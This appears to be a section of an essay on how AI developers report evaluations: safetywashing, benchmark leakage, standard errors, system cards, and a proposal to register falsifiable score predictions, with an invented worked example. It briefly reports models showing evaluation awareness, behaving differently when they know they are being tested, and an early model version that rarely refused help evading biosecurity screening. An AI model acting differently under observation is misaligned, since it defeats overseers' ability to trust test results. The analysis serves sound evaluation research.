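A safety score can also rise because the model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Developers could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

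The link between safety scores and capability varied by subject. Scores for truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks were among those that rose with capability. Scores for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were only weakly related to it. More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on the risk of helping someone build weapons.

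A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more may tell users fewer falsehoods in practice, which benefits them whatever the cause. But the correlation counts against the claim that a developer's safety work produced the gain. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that the model is safer than others of similar capability.

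The 2024 study found only a weak link between bias and capability, but in Desai and colleagues' 2026 rankings, the bias benchmark BBQ was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. These relationships depend on the choice of benchmarks and models, so a correlation found in 2024 cannot be relied on to hold for the next model.

OpenAI's figures from real use of four successive models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, allow a small check on whether capability predicts behaviour outside the benchmarks. Per 100,000 replies, cases of hateful content went from 11 to 38, then 18 and 39, while cases of help with violent wrongdoing went from 35 to 20, then 25 and 16. Failures involving self-harm fell from 5.6 to 3.7, and sexual content rose from 69 to 110. Four models are a very small sample, and OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models between and during these releases. But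 if each model was more capable than the last, general capability alone would not have predicted the reversals or which kinds of failure became more common.

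## What an evaluation report would have to state

People who want to know how an AI system will do on new work usually start with its system card, a long report on the model's training, capabilities and risks that the developer publishes at release. Recent cards explain in some detail how the developer obtained each score, but they are much less useful for predicting scores on new work.

### What developers report now

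Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports capability scores averaged over five runs of the finished model, unless it notes otherwise. Readers can tell from this how many times Anthropic ran the final model on each test, but not how many earlier versions it had scored on the same tasks.

Anthropic gives standard errors for some tests, but they don't all measure the same uncertainty. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Fable 5.1 made 15 attempts at each, 990 in all, and succeeded in 55.8 per cent of them. Anthropic puts the standard error at 1.6 to 2 points for every model it tested, which matches the formula for independent attempts:

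$$\sqrt{\frac{0.558 \times 0.442}{990}} \approx 0.016$$

Fifteen attempts at one task give less information about how well a model does the work overall than one attempt at each of 15 different tasks. Suppose a model always solved 37 of the 66 tasks and never solved the other 29. It would score 56 per cent every time, but its score on a different selection of 66 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a similar test with 70 tasks, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It says most of this uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, because models solve most of them either nearly always or almost never. The larger standard error, which includes the effect of task selection, is more useful to a scientist with a new task.

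Anthropic deals with leakage one benchmark at a time. When Fable 5.1 took Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, with web access, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test. It had another Claude model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Fable 5.1 had found it on a page about the test. These steps address leakage during the test, but not during training. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems based on research papers from June 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7. Mythos 5.1's training data also run to June 2026. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and says it cannot rule out some contamination. The 4.6-point lead is about two problems, so a few leaked papers could account for it.

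Some earlier cards treated leakage more systematically. Anthropic gave it a separate section in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 and again in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Section 6*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card's capabilities chapter, Anthropic checked whether its coding results held up after it filtered out problems the model might have memorised. It omitted one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about leakage. The contents list for the Fable 5.1 card has no such section, which makes it hard to compare leakage checks across models.

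Cards now also include results from private tests. The Legal Agent Benchmark, by the company Harvey AI, counts a task as passed only if the model meets every criterion. In Anthropic's run, Fable 5.1 passed 19.1 per cent of 1,235 public tasks. In a run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, it passed 16.7 per cent of 120 held-out tasks. The held-out result has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 2.4-point gap is not evidence of overfitting. The two runs also used different software and effort settings.

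A third result for the same model and benchmark, reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is much lower, with a pass rate of 6.67 per cent. The model's weights were the same each time, so the choice of tasks, the surrounding software or the settings must account for most of the difference. Vals AI also found that safeguards often stopped Fable 5.1 from completing tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, and that other Claude models were then used instead. On SRE Bench this happened in 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.9 per cent with the other models' successes included and 10.7 per cent without them. A score therefore means little unless the report identifies the complete system that produced it.

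OpenAI has moved closer to making predictions about use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the work that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does inside the company. In a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares two simulated rates. To test it as a forecast, OpenAI would have to compare those rates with the rates in real use, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

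OpenAI also discusses how far its alignment results generalise and how evaluation awareness limits them. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without an estimate of the effect's size and direction, readers can't use the rate of misbehaviour in tests to predict the rate in use.

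### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly the most capable ones) to evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

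Signatories to the Code's safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test itself, and external validity means that it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators.

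In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. The guidance is advisory and recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share details of the test and qualify their claims.

A developer could follow all of these rules and recommendations without stating what score it expects on questions that nobody has written yet. Asking for external validity comes closest to requiring such a prediction, but a developer can argue for external validity in general terms without predicting anything that could turn out to be wrong.

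### Registering a prediction

Political scientists often make predictions that nobody can check. *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science* (Miller 2024) draws on a dataset of 5,559 articles from leading international relations journals. Of these, 817 contained a prediction, but only 27 predicted a specific event within a stated period. Miller judged that at most 12 of those 27 made a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong.

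Miller could score 23 predictions from those 12 articles and found 18 correct, or 78 per cent, but that figure has no baseline.

To make predictions easier to check, Miller proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. The researcher makes a prediction for every known case that the theory covers, and states the values of the causes and how to score the result.
2. The researcher posts the predictions on a public registry that records every later change.
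3. Once the outcomes are known, the researcher or someone else scores all the predictions together and compares them with a baseline.

In ordinary preregistration, researchers register a plan, collect their data and publish when they have results. Miller wants them to publish their predictions before the results are in, because the outcome may be years away. In the 27 articles, the median wait for the predicted event was eight years. AI evaluators would have a much shorter wait, since they can commission new questions within weeks.

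The first step would also work for AI evaluation. A developer that claims its model is good at office work would have to register predictions for spreadsheets, scheduling and every other kind of work the claim covers, including any kind it expects the model to do badly at.

One of Miller's rules would need changing. Under that rule, a prediction counts neither for nor against the theory if a cause takes a different value from the registered one. This is reasonable when a predicted war depended on an alliance that later collapsed. But the equivalent for AI is a change to the system, which the developer controls, so a developer could escape an unwelcome result by releasing an update before the test. A registry could prevent this by requiring developers to keep the registered version available for testing and by publishing how many predictions each developer had voided.

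Developers could also register in advance what a result would mean. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks how high the estimate would have had to be to change it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least lists the evaluations used to assess each risk level in separate sections from those that are only informational.

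Even a published threshold leaves room for reinterpretation. When Anthropic tested whether agents could run an influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign had targeted simulated people. That may be a good reason, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets would be simulated, and it could have registered then that a score in this range would lead to a further test with human participants.

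### What carries over from REFORMS

REFORMS is a checklist that Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 colleagues published in 2024 for scientific studies that use machine learning. It has 32 items, ranging from the purpose of a study to the limits of its conclusions. Many apply to AI evaluation with little change, while others depend on information that only the developer has:

| Item in REFORMS | Equivalent in an AI evaluation report | Difficulty |
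|---|---|---|
| Population that the claim covers | The kinds of task, users and period | Developers prefer broad claims |
| Separation of training and test data | How the developer searched for test questions, and what it found | Outsiders usually can't check |
| Legitimate predictors | What the system could look up during the test | Agents find routes that nobody expected |
| Method of choosing the model | How many versions the developer scored on this test | Developers rarely publish the number |
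| Baseline | The previous model's score, or general ability | A weak baseline flatters the new model |
| Uncertainty | An interval for new questions | Repeated attempts can make it too narrow |
| Data and code | The questions, prompts and scoring software | Publishing the questions uses up the test |
| Where the claim should not hold | Languages, tools or lengths of task outside the test | Developers have little reason to volunteer them |

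Researchers get even seemingly routine questions about outcomes and baselines wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether the models in Kaufman and colleagues' civil-war example were meant to predict the start of a war or an ongoing one. Kaufman and colleagues had also tuned one of their baselines, a penalised regression, so badly that it always predicted peace. A developer can make the same mistake by running a competitor's model with unsuitable settings.

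### One entry in full

Suppose a developer claims that its model can answer questions about company accounts. All the details below are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model answers about 80 per cent of such questions correctly |
| System | The version of 1 March, with no web access and one attempt per question |
| Population | Questions about annual reports, written by an outside firm's accountants under fixed instructions |
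| First test | 400 of 500 correct |
| Exposure | The developer searched its training data and found no copies, but can't exclude paraphrases |
| Earlier use | The developer scored six versions on the 500 questions and chose the best |
| Prediction | 73.4 to 86.6 per cent of 200 new questions correct, with 95 per cent probability |
| Baseline | 74 per cent, the previous model's score on the first test |
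| Scoring | Whether the result falls in the interval, and whether 80 or 74 per cent is closer to it |
| Deadline | The outside firm runs the new test by 1 June |

The interval has to allow for luck in both tests. If the model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ questions has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and its score on $m$ new questions has a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. The two sets are independent, so the variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of these. The developer doesn't know $p$ and uses the first score, 0.8, in its place:

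$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 0.0335$$

In a normal distribution, 95 per cent of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Here that is 6.6 percentage points either side of the mean, which gives the registered interval of 147 to 173 correct answers out of 200. A confidence interval for the model's true accuracy would be narrower, at 76.5 to 83.5 per cent, because it leaves out the chance variation in the second test.

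In June the model answers 142 of the new questions correctly, or 71 per cent. This is five fewer than the lowest number in the interval, so the prediction has failed. The developer's figure is off by 9 points and the baseline by only 3, so a customer would have predicted this result more accurately by assuming that the new model was no improvement on the old one.

The miss shows that the 80 per cent figure was a poor guide to these 200 questions. It doesn't show that the model is bad at accounts, since it still answered most of them. Nor does it show which assumption was wrong, because the prediction relied on several together:

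| Explanation | How it could have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Training data contained paraphrases of the first questions | Give both sets to a comparable model trained before the first set existed |
| Harder questions | The accountants had used up the obvious topics | Have people who have seen neither set answer both |
| Drift | The system changed, or new annual reports follow different rules | Rerun the first test, and compare new questions about old and recent reports |
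| Chance | The new set happened to suit the model badly | Commission another set |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If every assumption held, a result at least this far from 80 per cent would occur about 0.7 per cent of the time. But if the developer had registered 20 such predictions, the probability of at least one miss this large would be about 13 per cent. The registry therefore has to show all 20, so that readers don't hear only about the worst.

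The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the accountants wrote five questions about each annual report, and success on questions about the same report has a correlation of 0.2. The standard error is then about a third larger and the interval runs from 71.2 to 88.8 per cent, so a result of 71 per cent would fall just outside it.

Leakage could explain the whole fall only if many questions had leaked. If the model answers 71 per cent of unseen questions and all leaked questions correctly, about 155 of the first 500 must have leaked to produce a score of 80 per cent. A smaller cause, also evident from the entry, is the selection of the best of six versions. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, this selection would have overstated the chosen version's accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. The registered interval was not adjusted for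 this, so it was probably centred too high.

The previous model can help separate the explanations. If it had no exposure to the first test and still falls from 74 to 68 per cent on the new questions, harder questions probably account for most of the new model's 9-point drop too. The remaining 3 points could come from leakage, selection or luck, since the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points if the errors are independent.

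A successful prediction would also have left some doubt. If the model's true accuracy on new questions were 75 per cent, its result would still fall inside the registered interval about seven times in ten. A test with 200 new questions can detect a large overstatement of accuracy but will usually miss one of 5 percentage points.

### What disclosure costs

More new questions would narrow the uncertainty, but good ones take a lot of work to produce. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review every candidate problem, or about ten reviews for each problem it kept, and many faulty problems still got through. OpenAI now recommends privately written tests, which it describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. In the accounts example, increasing the new set from 200 to 2,000 questions would narrow the interval from 6.6 points on either side to 3.9. Adding more after that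 would narrow it only slightly, because the 500 questions in the first test become the main source of uncertainty.

Keeping questions private means they stay useful for longer, but it stops other researchers from repeating the test. It can also prevent the test from being run. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, and according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators withheld their private prompts because of this policy. An independent organisation could hold the questions and run the test on computers where the developer can't record them, though readers would then have to trust that organisation.

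Outside testers already work with developers before release, and their reports show how quickly a held-out test can become part of development. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when an outer layer of safeguards was switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

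The testing was useful because it led to a repair. But once OpenAI had responded to the result, the benchmark was no longer fully held out for the updated version, so that version's perfect score is weaker evidence of how it would handle new requests. An outside tester could withhold some requests when it reports a fault and run them only on the repaired version.

A full account of leakage might also reveal what a developer trained on, which competitors would like to know and copyright holders might use in court. The developer could still report how it searched the training data for benchmark questions, how many matches it found, and how the model scored without the matching questions, all without publishing the data. An auditor with access to the data could repeat the search. Such searches would not find rules that the model had learned only from rewards, so the developer would also have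 to disclose whether it had trained the model on the benchmark's tasks or close copies.

Developers could meet a requirement to register predictions by choosing easy ones. A developer that predicts a score between 50 and 100 per cent will seldom be wrong. Forecasters discourage this with a scoring rule that penalises width as well as error. For a 95 per cent interval from $l$ to $u$ and a result $x$ outside it, the penalty is

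$$(u-l) + 40 \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearer end})$$

and for a result inside it, the penalty is just the width. If the assumptions behind the accounts prediction are correct, its interval has an average penalty of about 16 points. The range from 50 to 100 has a penalty of at least 50. The wide interval wins only when the narrow one misses badly, as it did here, with a penalty of about 111 points. A developer with doubts about leakage or drift therefore has a reason to widen its interval, but not to make it useless.

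A scoring rule can't stop a developer from choosing easy subjects. Miller proposes requiring predictions for every case the claim covers. Outsiders could also choose the tasks and make their own predictions from the developer's published scores. If a customer or testing organisation predicts the new results better than the developer does, readers have some reason to trust the developer's next claim less.

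Miller acknowledges that researchers may expect to lose more from a failed prediction than they gain from a correct one, but points out that the same was true of other rigorous tests. Registration became standard for experiments in political science anyway, and Miller suggests that journal editors could encourage it for predictions too. Miller also calls registration a "win-win", because a failed prediction shows a researcher how to improve the theory. That argument is weaker for a company, which can learn the same lesson from a private test without giving its competitors a bad result to publicize. No editor decides whether an AI company may publish a system card, so the pressure would have to come from regulators and large customers. A customer could, for example, tie part of its payment to the model's score on new questions the customer has written.
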